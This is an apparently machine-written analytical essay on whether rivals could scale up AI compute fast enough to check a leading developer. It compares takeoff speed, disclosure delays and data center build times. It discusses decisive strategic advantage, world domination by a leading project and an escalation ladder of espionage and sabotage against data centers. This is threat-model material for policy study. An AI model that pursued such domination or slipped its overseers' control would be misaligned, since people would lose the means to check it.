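# Mobilization Time and Takeoff Time: Could Rivals Scale Up Fast Enough to Check a Leading AI Developer?

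## What the question is and how the two times are compared

In debates about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), the multipolar check is the restraint that several comparably strong actors place on any one of them. The actors are the companies that build the most capable AI systems and the states that host, fund or compete with those companies. Many people expect the check to hold, reasoning roughly that inventions spread, that no single project can out-invent all the others combined, and that the others would form a coalition against any project that edged ahead. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) describes this hope in similar terms, then argues that one project might get far enough ahead anyway.

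In a passage written for Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a set of reading-group notes, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a small group with better technology will still do research more slowly than the rest of the world unless its technological advantage outweighs its smaller size. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely.

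The billion-dollar budget is out of date. Multiplying it by 10,000 gives $10 trillion of effective effort, which a project spending $100 billion would reach with only a hundredfold jump. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, in *The AI Balance of Power*, puts private investment in AI across the whole United States at more than $109 billion in 2024. The bigger difficulty is that Christiano's argument compares total resources. Most of the world's money, factories and engineers serve purposes other than AI, and they can help check a leader only after someone redirects them to AI. That takes time, during which the leader keeps advancing.

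A follower (any developer, state or bloc behind the leader) has latent capacity in the money, industry, chips, electricity and talent that it could turn to AI but has not yet. Its mobilized capacity is what it already uses to train and run AI systems. A country can have much more of one than of the other. By Segal's figures, China held about 15 percent of the world's performance in clusters of GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, in May 2025, against about 75 percent for the United States. Yet China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, even if the United States attracts the most talented. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who had something similar in mind when he warned that the race could look very different "if and when the CCP mobilizes", meaning the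 Chinese Communist Party. How much a follower can rely on its latent capacity depends on how long it takes to mobilize.

### Bostrom's comparison of takeoff speed and lag

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination, whether or not the project uses them. To answer this, he compared two durations. The first is the takeoff, which he defined as the period between human-level AI and superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people in practically every field. (Under another convention, takeoff starts when AI has automated much of AI research, which may not be the same moment.) The second is the lag between the leading project and the next one.

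*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists Bostrom's three takeoff speeds as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months to years) and slow (decades to centuries). His chapter 5 uses looser ranges, in which a fast takeoff can take weeks and a slow one starts at "many years".

He estimated the lag from six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered strategically important, looking at how far the second country trailed the first. The gaps included about 49 months for the fission bomb, 60 for missiles with several independently targeted warheads, 4 for satellites and 1 for putting a person in space. A typical lag is therefore a few months to a few years.

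Comparing the two durations gives three cases. A fast takeoff lasts a few days, so even with a one-month lead, the leader almost certainly finishes before anyone else begins. In a slow takeoff, a lag of a year or two is a small part of the total time, so several projects go through the takeoff in parallel and none gets far enough ahead to overwhelm the rest. A moderate takeoff could produce either outcome.

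In the moderate case, being in takeoff at the same time as the leader may not help a follower. Bostrom imagined a takeoff of twelve months and a leader six months ahead. Suppose each project takes nine months to reach the crossover, the point at which the AI contributes more to its own improvement than all the people working on it, and three more to reach superintelligence. The leader reaches superintelligence at month 12. The follower, which started at month 6, does not reach the crossover until month 15. The example depends on most of the gain coming at the end. If progress came at a steady pace, the follower would be halfway through its takeoff when the leader finished, and much better placed to resist.

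How worried to be therefore depends on how fast a takeoff one expects. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one. *Superintelligence 6*, the reading-group notes on his previous chapter, calls his argument for this view one of the most controversial in the book and rejects it.

Several of Kokotajlo's historical gaps are between two superpowers that were already working on the same technology, so they are poor evidence of how long a country takes to start from nothing. Knowledge alone also did not close these gaps quickly. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, but as he points out, it still took four years longer than the United States to make a bomb. Similarly, a rival that stole an AI developer's software would still need its own data centers.

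### The timing test

In its simplest form Bostrom's comparison takes the lag as given. Followers can react, though, and the hope for a multipolar check depends on their reacting. What matters then is whether the reaction fits into the time left for it:

**A check by catching up works only if mobilization time is shorter than the response window.**

Mobilization time runs from the first sign that a leader is pulling away until a follower's added compute (the chips, data centers and electricity used to train and run AI), models and deployed systems are in use. The response window runs from that same sign until followers can no longer check the leader. Each week that a follower overlooks the sign therefore leaves it less time to respond.

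The response window is related to the length of the takeoff but can be much longer or shorter. It may be longer because a leader with far better AI still has to turn it into power over others. It may be shorter if the leader passes the point of no return partway through the takeoff, or if the first sign comes late. A late sign is a real worry in the rapid takeoff that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes, where the acceleration happens inside AI laboratories before it has much effect on the wider economy. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), however, raises the possibility that AI becomes superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics or cyber operations long before it does so generally, which would give outsiders more time to respond.

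Knowing how far behind a follower is today is also not enough to answer the question. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a modelling paper on agreements to restrain AI, distinguishes calendar lag, the time since the leader was where the follower is now, from catch-up time, how long the leader could halt and still remain ahead. A follower that moves at half the leader's past speed would need twelve months to make up a six-month calendar lag, even if the leader stood still.

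Mobilization itself breaks into five steps:

1. **Noticing.** Somebody on the follower's side has to see the sign and recognise it for what it is.
2. **Deciding.** People with authority have to commit to a response, which usually means taking money, power or chips from someone who wanted them for something else.
3. **Obtaining compute.** The follower buys or builds new capacity, or takes over machines that are busy with other work.
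4. **Training.** The follower produces a better model, including whatever research it needs to know what to train.
5. **Deploying.** The follower puts the model to work in enough laboratories, firms, networks or armed forces to make a difference to the leader.

The steps can partly overlap. A government can settle its response in advance, so that deciding takes days once the sign appears. Researchers can test methods on existing machines while builders put up the new data center, and a large training run can start on the first chips installed. Agencies can rebuild their systems around an older model and swap in the new one when it is ready. Diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods through publication, imitation, hiring, copying of outputs or theft, mostly shortens the training step and does little to speed up construction. Some steps must still happen in order. A follower cannot react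 to a sign it has missed (though a nervous one may mobilize on suspicion alone), and a training run that needs a given amount of compute cannot finish until the follower has had enough chips running for long enough.

An example with illustrative round numbers, not forecasts, shows how much the overlaps matter. Suppose noticing takes 3 months, deciding 3, obtaining compute 18, training 6 and deploying 6, for a total of 36 months if done in sequence. If the follower trains during the last six months of construction, on the part of the data center already running, and does half of the deployment work during training, the total falls to 27 months. With a response window of 30 months, the follower succeeds only if it overlaps the stages. With a window of 24 months, it fails either way. A follower that already owned enough chips could skip the 18 months of building and, with the same overlap between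 training and deployment, finish in 15 months, within even the shorter window. It could do this without being richer than the others, because its capacity is already mobilized and theirs is latent.

### What a follower has to achieve

The test leaves open what "checking" a leader requires, and a follower could aim at several standards, each with its own mobilization time.

Parity, meaning AI about as capable as the leader's, is the most demanding standard, but even parity allows a rival to lag slightly. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, considers a race to superintelligence between the United States and China. It argues that the outcome depends on the gap in capability, and that there is no threshold where arriving a week early would decide the race. If China's AI always stayed nearly as good as America's, China would be unlikely to lose its power.

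A follower might also settle for defences strong enough to deny the leader victory, without being able to win itself. Wu (2022), in the student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, argues that this usually takes less time than building the means to dominate, and that a scientific breakthrough does not immediately bring power. Chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first atomic bomb did not explode until July 1945, and having it did not give the United States control of the world. If Wu is right, the mobilization time that followers must fit into the window is shorter than "catching up" suggests. But Wu offers no measurements for "usually", and in some fields defence takes longer. In cyber operations, for example, a defender has to close every flaw because an attacker needs only one. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*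 is more hopeful about cyber defence, on the ground that attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI systems and keep pace with each other.

The remaining standard is a credible threat, meaning the ability to impose a loss that the leader will not accept, even if the leader would win the fight. This may require no new AI, since a state with nuclear weapons already has such a threat. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may be much harder to achieve than a threat of destruction, because it may require the leader to be safe from existing and future attacks.

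The dispute is over how long existing threats would stay credible. Amadori and colleagues describe a "dominance doctrine", whose adherents expect the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI to be able to neutralize its opponents' defences cheaply. Aschenbrenner, for example, suggests that better sensors and thousands of interceptors built by robot factories could weaken a nuclear deterrent. These are predictions about weapons that nobody has built. If they came true, a follower that had relied on its missiles would discover late in the response window that it needed another way to check the leader, and it would still have to go through all five steps of mobilization.

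History doesn't settle which standard is enough. Between 1945 and 1949, only the United States had the atomic bomb, yet the Soviet Union kept its independence without parity. Wu infers that the American lead was too small to allow domination. Bostrom thought the United States may have had a decisive military advantage, or been in a position to get one, and held back. Both accounts fit the facts because the United States never tried to dominate.

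A leader could also gain economic dominance, and a military threat gives little protection against that. RAND, the American research organization, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that widens as AI capabilities, real-world deployment and reinvestment reinforce one another, until falling behind becomes essentially permanent. A follower could deter invasion throughout and still end up poor and dependent. To prevent this, it would need near parity in deployment as well as in models.

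### When the leader is a company

The leader may be a company or a state. If it is a company, its own government can check it by law. The government can require a licence, block a product, break up the company or take it over, without needing a data center the size of the company's. Bostrom expected governments to try to nationalize any project on their territory that they thought was close to takeoff. For this kind of check, mobilization time is only the time the government needs to notice, decide and enforce.

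Few governments could outspend private AI developers. By Segal's figures, American private investment in AI was $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research and development in fiscal year 2025. But governments can also use their legal powers, and they do. In a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons in late 2025 and early 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic, a leading American AI company, a supply chain risk. Anthropic's Claude model was supporting American military operations in Iran at the time, which suggests how much a government can come to depend on a firm it is trying to restrain.

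A legal check can also come too late, because a company's AI may become capable enough for the company to defy the state before the government acts. The leading laboratories understand their systems better than regulators do, as Segal notes, so the noticing step may be slow even for a government with every power it needs. A government also cannot license or nationalize a laboratory in another country. Where a state and its companies act together, as Segal thinks they largely do in China under the Party's command, foreign rivals face a single leader that their own laws cannot restrain.

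## When followers notice and decide to respond

People usually approve a mobilization only after seeing a sign that the leader is pulling away. In the earlier illustrative example, overlapping the later stages cut the total to 27 months, including six months for noticing and deciding. A follower that did both in one month would finish in 22 months, within the 24-month window, without building anything faster.

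The signs tend to appear first inside the leading company. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that developers use their newest systems internally before anyone else gets them. A company could therefore automate much of its own research without outsiders noticing.

### How far internal models run ahead

Claude Mythos Preview has the clearest public dates. Anthropic wrote in the system card, its report on the model's abilities and risks, that an early version became available for internal use on 24 February 2026. The public learned of the model 30 days later, on 26 March, only because of an accidental data leak. Some customers were already testing it by then (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*). Anthropic published the system card on 7 April, six weeks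 after internal use began, and even then gave the model only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

The date when OpenAI first used its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, internally is not public. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions an initial period of restricted internal deployment but does not date it. Outsiders first heard of Astra through press reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had shown it to politicians and regulators in Washington, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its "next major model" Astra*. OpenAI then confirmed the name in an announcement that the software developer Simon Willison linked to on his dated blog on 1 August (Willison, 2026). A little over a month later, on 3 September, OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organizations and promised wider access "in the coming days", as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI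 era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Internal use must have started before the August announcement, because the announcement was about ten open mathematical problems that an internal version had already solved.

The third case is the unreleased OpenAI model behind the mathematics manuscripts of October 2026. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company had been training the model since 28 August and by 1 September was confident enough in it to set it to work on the most famous open problems in mathematics. When the first customers got GPT‑6 Astra on 3 September, OpenAI already had agents running on this better model. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to one of the problems and described the model as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", but gave no release date. Outsiders had received one earlier hint, when OpenAI's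 *Path to Astra* (2026) disclosed that a large training run had restarted on 28 August, but they could not tell from that post how good the result would be.

Only two of these models have a publicly known date for the start of internal use or training. Outsiders learned of Mythos Preview 30 days after internal use began, and of what the unreleased OpenAI model could do eleven days after its training began. Neither case shows how long a developer can keep a model secret, because a leak exposed Mythos Preview and OpenAI wanted to publicize its model's mathematical ability. A developer that wanted to hide a model would presumably take longer to mention it. Without the leak, outsiders might have learned of Mythos Preview six weeks after internal use began.

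Six weeks of silence is short compared with a two-year mobilization, but it would matter much more in a takeoff. Chan and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI progress becomes ten times faster, so a year of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. Six weeks of silence would then hide more than a year of progress at today's pace.

Followers may also know that a model exists without being able to use it. That knowledge may be enough for a government deciding whether to mobilize, but a developer that hopes to learn by copying the model's outputs needs access, as does anyone who wants to test the leader's claims. OpenAI reserved Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities for a small group of testers, so a rival who tries the ordinary version will underestimate the leader's capabilities.

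### What shortens the delay

A law could require developers to report on models that they use only internally. Chan and colleagues argue that existing rules, such as California's and New York's laws on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice, either fail to cover internal research use adequately or do not specify what to report. They propose standard reports to governments and outside auditors, with indicators such as the share of research contributions that AI systems produce and the rate at which algorithms become more efficient. These indicators are more useful to a follower than benchmark scores because they help show whether the leader is speeding up.

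A reporting duty that begins at release would miss the important period, when a developer is using a model only in-house. The Trump administration's AI framework, as The Decoder described it when it was still a plan, would have developers submit models to the federal government before public release. A developer that kept its best model in-house would have nothing to submit. Some of what governments now learn comes from developers who volunteer it. When OpenAI delayed Astra in August, a White House official said the company had told the administration voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

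Outside evaluators with access inside a company could give an earlier warning. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent evaluators test models before internal deployment, or that auditors work permanently inside some companies, much as resident inspectors do at American nuclear plants. An evaluator with that access to Mythos Preview could have raised the alarm by 24 February, a month before the leak.

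An evaluator that reports to Washington helps the American government check an American company, but it doesn't help Beijing or a European government unless Washington passes the report on. Chan and colleagues also want countries to share information about incidents and agree on norms for reporting early-warning indicators, but a leading state that hopes to stay ahead has a reason to do this slowly.

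Rival states therefore spy on AI developers. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think a single unknown flaw in a phone or an office chat program would be enough to spy on most AI companies. Developers have tightened security since then. OpenAI now encrypts saved versions of Astra and restricts access to them, which protects the model better than it protects staff conversations about it. Spying also poses a problem for coalitions, because a government that learns of a breakthrough from a spy may be unable to show its allies how it knows.

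Preparation also shortens the delay, because followers decide how to respond before the sign appears. Chan and colleagues recommend making emergency plans for several kinds of extreme AI progress and rehearsing them in war games, since an intelligence explosion would outpace ordinary policymaking.

OpenAI's response to its Astra tests shows how quickly a rule written in advance can work. In December 2023, the company published its Preparedness Framework, which links levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. On the night of 6 August 2026, after several days of tests, it concluded that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity and that it could not rule this out. At that level, a model can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI disclosed this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier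 of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and said it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls.

A state could write similar rules for mobilization, with reserved electricity, options on chips and a budget that the government may spend once certain indicators appear. This preparation costs money even if the indicators never appear, because idle chips lose value quickly. But plans and legal authority are cheap compared with data centers, and they cut some of the same months from mobilization.

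### What lengthens the delay

Even people with full access to a model can find the evidence hard to interpret. Anthropic asked whether Mythos Preview could compress two years of AI progress into one, which is nearly what a follower would want to know. The model did so well on many of the objectively scored tests that they were no longer very informative, so Anthropic had to rely on noisy trends in past results and the impressions of staff who had used the model. The model's gains were above the earlier trend, but Anthropic attributed them to causes other than AI speeding up research. It concluded that the model had not crossed this threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. A foreign analyst would have to answer the same question with far less evidence.

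OpenAI also took 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" on 7 August to finding on 1 September that Astra met the Critical level. It could act on 7 August only because its rule allowed it to act on a possibility. A follower that waits for confirmation loses those weeks, and probably many more.

A follower that acts before it is certain will sometimes respond to false alarms. Suppose one in twenty big jumps by a leader is the start of a real breakaway, and a follower's analysts raise the alarm for 90 percent of the real ones and 20 percent of the rest. Out of 1,000 jumps, they would correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag 190, so only about 19 percent of alarms would be correct. Mobilizing could still make sense if the loss it prevents is more than about five times its cost. But after several false alarms, a finance minister may not want to fund another mobilization.

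A rumour of this kind helped lead to the Navier–Stokes result. On 1 September OpenAI heard that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, and partly in response it set its new model to work on all those still open. It later learned that the rumour was about an Anthropic employee and a New York University professor, who had solved a related but different problem. The rumour had overstated what its rival had done, but OpenAI risked little by reacting quickly, because it already had the chips and the model, and a mistake would have wasted a few days of computing.

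A government that wants to build something is in a worse position, because new spending normally needs a budget, which many legislatures pass once a year. Acting as a coalition is harder still. Every member benefits if the others restrain the leader, whether or not it has contributed, so each is tempted to let the others go first. An ally of the leading state may also prefer to get access to the leader's models rather than pay to build its own. Developers already choose who gets their strongest systems, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and a leader that wanted to divide its rivals could offer access as a reward for staying out of the coalition.

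### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A follower can also try to check a leader by threatening to disable the leader's project rather than building anything itself. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states would see a rival's vastly more powerful AI as a threat to their survival, whether or not the rival kept control of it, and would act before the project was complete. If every state expects this, none should dare to bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes relations between the AI superpowers.

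In the paper's example of an escalation ladder, a state starts with espionage and moves on to covert sabotage of training, then to open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them. Physical attacks on the same targets come next, though according to the paper these would probably be unnecessary. The last step is a wider conflict, including threats against things unrelated to AI.

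A state that is years behind in AI can still have the hackers and missiles to attack the leader. In the illustrative example, this response doesn't require the months spent obtaining compute, training and deploying, so the delay is only the six months of noticing and deciding.

But the saboteur has less time and needs better information. A follower trying to catch up can keep trying until the leader is able to dominate it. Sabotage has to come before the leader finishes the system, or at least before the leader copies it to places the saboteur cannot reach. The saboteur also has to know which project to hit and where. Acting on a hunch is riskier for the saboteur, because an attack could start a war, while building a data center may only waste money. Deterrence also depends on what the leader believes beforehand. A leader that expects to finish unnoticed has little reason to hold back, even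 if its rival would have found out.

States probably could not see enough of a rival's AI development. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues note that satellites would easily spot a huge government compound built to develop superintelligence. Satellites would not spot a software breakthrough in existing data centers, where Chan and colleagues fear that research could accelerate without outside visibility. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes espionage and inspections as remedies. It argues that a state can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, and that AI systems might one day carry them out, reporting only whether a site complies without revealing its code. However, it calls AI inspectors speculative. Inspections would also take time to negotiate, so they would mainly help states that agree on them before anyone pulls ahead.

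It is also hard for rivals to decide where to draw the line. If IAPS is right that the race has no decisive threshold, a leader could advance in steps each too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make the escalation ladder common knowledge and to distinguish destabilizing projects from ordinary consumer services. But their ladder ranks the responses, not the AI capabilities that would trigger them. They also say that a project can expect an attack if any rival considers the risk unacceptable, which may deter an ambitious leader but could also cause many false alarms.

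A leader might also try to protect its data centers by burying them. The authors reply that this would take three to five times as long as normal construction and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and that rivals could sabotage the site during construction. This is a fairly good answer as long as frontier AI needs enormous facilities. It would be weaker if software progress let a leader do the same work with fewer chips spread over many sites, and the authors accept that inspections would matter more in that case.

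The gravest objection is that the threat could lead to war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as proficient as the best people in every cognitive field. They think such a war is especially plausible when a state cannot credibly promise not to dominate the others. Hendrycks and colleagues hope to limit the danger by preferring cyberattacks to physical ones and by having states build data centers far from cities. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow for "carefully crafted" deterrence measures alongside cooperation, which they prefer. They also question whether winning the race would bring complete domination, and a government that shares this doubt has less reason to carry out the threat.

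History only partly supports the claim that states "will not sit by quietly". Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The Americans knew roughly what was coming and had the means to stop it, but they decided that an attack was not worth the risk, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

Successful sabotage would mostly buy time, since the leader can repair the damage and start again. The standoff is not meant to last for decades, and states are supposed to use it to set up verification. A follower that hopes to compete benefits from the delay only as far as it closes the gap in the meantime, and it will close very little if it has not started building before the sabotage.

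## How long it takes to build new computing capacity

In the earlier example, obtaining compute took 18 months, longer than any other step of mobilization. Real projects have taken from about four months to well over three years. Part of that range comes from differences in what people count as the start and end of a project, but much of it comes from how long a site waits for electricity.

### From cleared land to running chips

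Stargate Abilene, in Texas, is the first site of Stargate, OpenAI's program of large data centers. The developer Crusoe built it, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, tracks data centers through satellite images and permits. Its page *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives dates for most of the work.

Crews began clearing land at the end of May 2024. The site already had a substation from 2022, which connects a large customer to the grid. Crusoe got a permit for a gas power plant on the site six days after applying, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Crusoe started building the first two buildings in September and ordered ten gas turbines in December. Oracle began delivering racks of Nvidia chips in June 2025, while crews were still working on the first building. That whole building was running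 by about 26 September.

Much of this work ran in parallel. A developer can apply for permits, order turbines and chips, and pour foundations in the same months. The last steps follow a stricter order. The chips need a roof, power and cooling before anyone can switch them on, and technicians then have to join them into one cluster. A large training run spreads a single model over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so a rack outside the network can't contribute. Epoch AI normally allows 150 days from a finished roof to first operation to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network.

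Power is usually the last part to be ready, so it usually determines how long a project takes. According to Cleanview, the wait for a grid connection in Northern Virginia has grown from two years to as much as seven. Builders can instead generate their own electricity, as Crusoe did, and perhaps move to the grid later.

Published build times differ even for Abilene's first phase. Cleanview counts 12 months from the start of vertical construction. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), gives 13 months until OpenAI energized the first phase. Epoch AI's dates put the time from land clearing to a fully running first building at 16 months.

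The later buildings fell behind schedule. Crusoe had planned to finish the third and fourth in March 2026, but Oracle indicated in late April that only the first two were operating. Epoch AI's *Changelog* then moved its estimate for the third and fourth to late May, and for the last pair from July to November. If those estimates hold, the full site will have taken 29 months to reach 824 megawatts of IT power (power for the computers, excluding cooling).

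On-site generation saves time where the grid is slow, but grid power turned out to be a quicker way to a gigawatt. Amazon began a data center for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at around the same time as Abilene and ran it on grid power. Cleanview estimates that New Carlisle passed one gigawatt in March 2026, when Abilene had a fifth as much. A developer with its own power plant also has to learn to run it. Abilene went offline for days at a time during its first winter because of trouble with power and cooling equipment.

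### How long it takes in different countries

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated how long a major operator would need to bring a 100-megawatt AI data center to first operation in each of ten countries. Their estimates include about 22 months for the United Arab Emirates, 24 for the United States, 34 for the United Kingdom, 40 for South Korea and 42 for Germany.

The American figure of 24 months is the midpoint between estimates of 18 months for projects with on-site power and 30 months for those on the grid. Among 20 large projects in Epoch AI's database, the averages were 13 and 25 months. The estimates add five months to each because queues for the grid have lengthened and the database may favour unusually fast projects. An American follower should therefore expect to take a year and a half if it can get its own generators, and two and a half years if it can't.

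The authors had fewer projects to draw on outside the United States. Their estimate of 39 months for a data center on the Indian grid rests mainly on two sites, in Mumbai and Chennai. They describe their confidence as moderate to high for the United States and moderate to low elsewhere, though they think the ranking of the countries is meaningful.

A government that decided to build would wait longer than any of these times. They are counted from when the developer announces the project or begins construction, usually after it has a permit, so they leave out early planning and land permits. One 100-megawatt data center in Mumbai took six years from the purchase of the land. The times also end when the first chips run. The paper assumes another 12 months before the whole site is working, which brings the totals to 36 months in the United States and 54 in Germany. The figure for the Emirates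 also leaves out the effect of the recent war between the United States and Iran, which the paper says could add six months to a year.

A hundred megawatts is also too small to train the most advanced models. Larger sites take longer to build, but less than proportionally, because builders put up several buildings at once. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* gives a median of 2 to 2.5 years from land clearing to one gigawatt. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports construction times for individual projects ranging from just over a year to about 3.6 years.

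The leader also builds during those years. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued for 24 months, the record would grow about elevenfold, and a follower that spent those two years copying today's largest data center would finish with less than a tenth of the capacity of the largest site at that time.

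In an emergency, extra money alone may speed up construction less than a government expects, because commercial builders are already in a hurry. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a year's delay costs the owner of a 100-megawatt American site about $550 million, more than it would lose if its electricity price doubled. Governments can do more by changing rules. The Texas grid operator lets power plants connect before all the transmission upgrades are complete, on condition that it can cut their output when lines are overloaded. It connects projects in two to three years, compared with five to seven elsewhere in the country.

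Data centers can make a similar bargain. The paper cites an International Energy Agency estimate that the United States and the European Union could fit in about 110 gigawatts of new data centers if those centers reduced their demand on the grid just 1 percent of the time. That is about seven times the 15.7 gigawatts of IT power in the 99 AI data centers that Epoch AI covers in one of its counts. A determined government could therefore get more power than one would expect from the queues, though it would still need the transformers and cables to deliver it.

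### Colossus and what its 122 days leave out

The best-known example of a fast build is Colossus, the data center that Elon Musk's AI company xAI (now part of SpaceX) built in Memphis, Tennessee. xAI says it had 100,000 chips running in 122 days and doubled that number in another 92.

The dates in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* roughly confirm the first number. Work began on 24 April 2024, and the site reached 100,000 chips by 2 September, 131 days later. The dates fit the second number less well, since the site reached 200,000 chips on 17 February 2025, more than five months after the first 100,000. The company reported running jobs on over 150,000 chips on that date, so it had by then joined most of them into a working cluster.

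*xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) describes the first Colossus as built from scratch, but xAI moved into a former Electrolux factory, so it did not have to wait for foundations, walls or a roof. It brought in mobile gas generators instead of waiting for a full grid connection. It also ran turbines before it had formal air permits, a step that Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider too unusual to guide other projects. xAI dropped an attempt to work with Oracle's cloud business and bought its own chips.

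The 122 days don't include the years others spent building the factory, and probably don't include all of the wait for chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the usual wait for tens of thousands of chips at about half a year, so with normal delivery times xAI would have had to order them before work began. The permanent power supply came later. In March 2025 workers had almost connected the second substation, and the third did not appear fully connected in satellite images until February 2026.

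Colossus 2, also in Memphis, shows that the company could do it again on a larger scale. *SpaceX Has Two AI Compute Stories*, an analysis of SpaceX's filing for its share offering, reports that the first cluster took 91 days. Ontiveros and colleagues estimate six months from the purchase of the warehouse, but they based this on a count of cooling units, before all the chips were running. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports that land clearing began at the end of February 2025 and that a first cluster of about 110,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 processors was in place by 19 October, nearly eight months later. By mid-June 2026, less than 16 months after clearing began, the site had reached 946 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI projects 1.5 gigawatts for February 2027.

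xAI again started from an existing building. For power, it bought a disused plant just across the state border in Mississippi, where regulators allowed it to run gas turbines for up to 12 months without a permit. It rented many of the turbines from a company that already owned them. Another follower could find a warehouse, and a government could waive its own permits, but rental turbines are limited in number.

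Building at this speed would change the result of the earlier example. The other steps in that example added 15 months, so the follower would have nine months to get a first cluster running if the response window is 24 months, or 15 months if the window is 30. Carnegie's figure of 18 months for an American site with its own power is too long for either window. Colossus 2's time of nearly eight months fits both, provided that the first cluster is large enough to train the model the follower needs.

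### Building in China

China isn't among Carnegie's ten countries, but satellite images give some idea of its pace. At Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, land clearing began in October 2023 and the first AI building started operating in June 2025, 20 months later (Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*). Another Inner Mongolian campus, which may serve TikTok's owner, ByteDance, had its first building 15 months after land clearing and a total of 221 megawatts after 20 months (Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*).

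These dates are estimates, based partly on the movement of cooling fans in the images. They suggest that China builds at about the ordinary American pace and more slowly than xAI. That is a little surprising, since China's government can override local opposition and speed up permits. One possible reason is that there is no point in rushing a building when the chips for it aren't ready.

Horinger has 170 megawatts of IT power, about 18 percent as much as Colossus 2, but only 7 percent as much computing capacity. Colossus 2 therefore gets around two and a half times as much computing from each megawatt, which reflects the scarcity of good chips in China. China can make up some of that difference with electricity, since it generates nearly two and a half times as much as the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think it has more than enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly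 produce.

DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, is building a data center of about a gigawatt in Inner Mongolia. It plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips there, on a schedule that depends on how many Huawei can make, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg, as summarized by TechNode (2026). The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* reports that the site could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028. DeepSeek intends to use the chips to answer users' requests and has no current plan to train models on them, so the site may help more with deploying models than with training them.

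### Turbines, transformers and chip plants

Data centers depend on power equipment that can take years to arrive. In North America, large transformers, which change the voltage between long-distance lines and customers, now take more than two years on average and sometimes five. Before the pandemic, they took one year. Large gas turbines take two to three years or more, and GE Vernova, one of the biggest makers, told buyers that it had sold out through 2028. Cleanview reports waits of up to seven years for the most efficient type.

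Developers have responded by buying many kinds of generating equipment. Crusoe's turbines for Abilene are adapted jet engines. The developer of a second Stargate site in Texas ordered more than 670 piston engines, and another developer bought engines from a company that makes them for cruise ships. Each substitute saves time only until too many developers want it. The wait for jet-engine turbines also lengthened once developers rushed to buy them.

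The chips come from a small number of plants, chiefly those of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes Nvidia's. A follower can get chips from existing production in about half a year if the maker has some to sell. If followers need more than the plants can produce, manufacturers have to upgrade plants or build new ones. Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade of an existing plant takes two years, including 12 to 18 months of waiting for equipment, largely from the Dutch company ASML. A new cutting-edge plant takes four to five years, including permits. Construction alone took about two and a half years for American plants built between 2010 and 2020.

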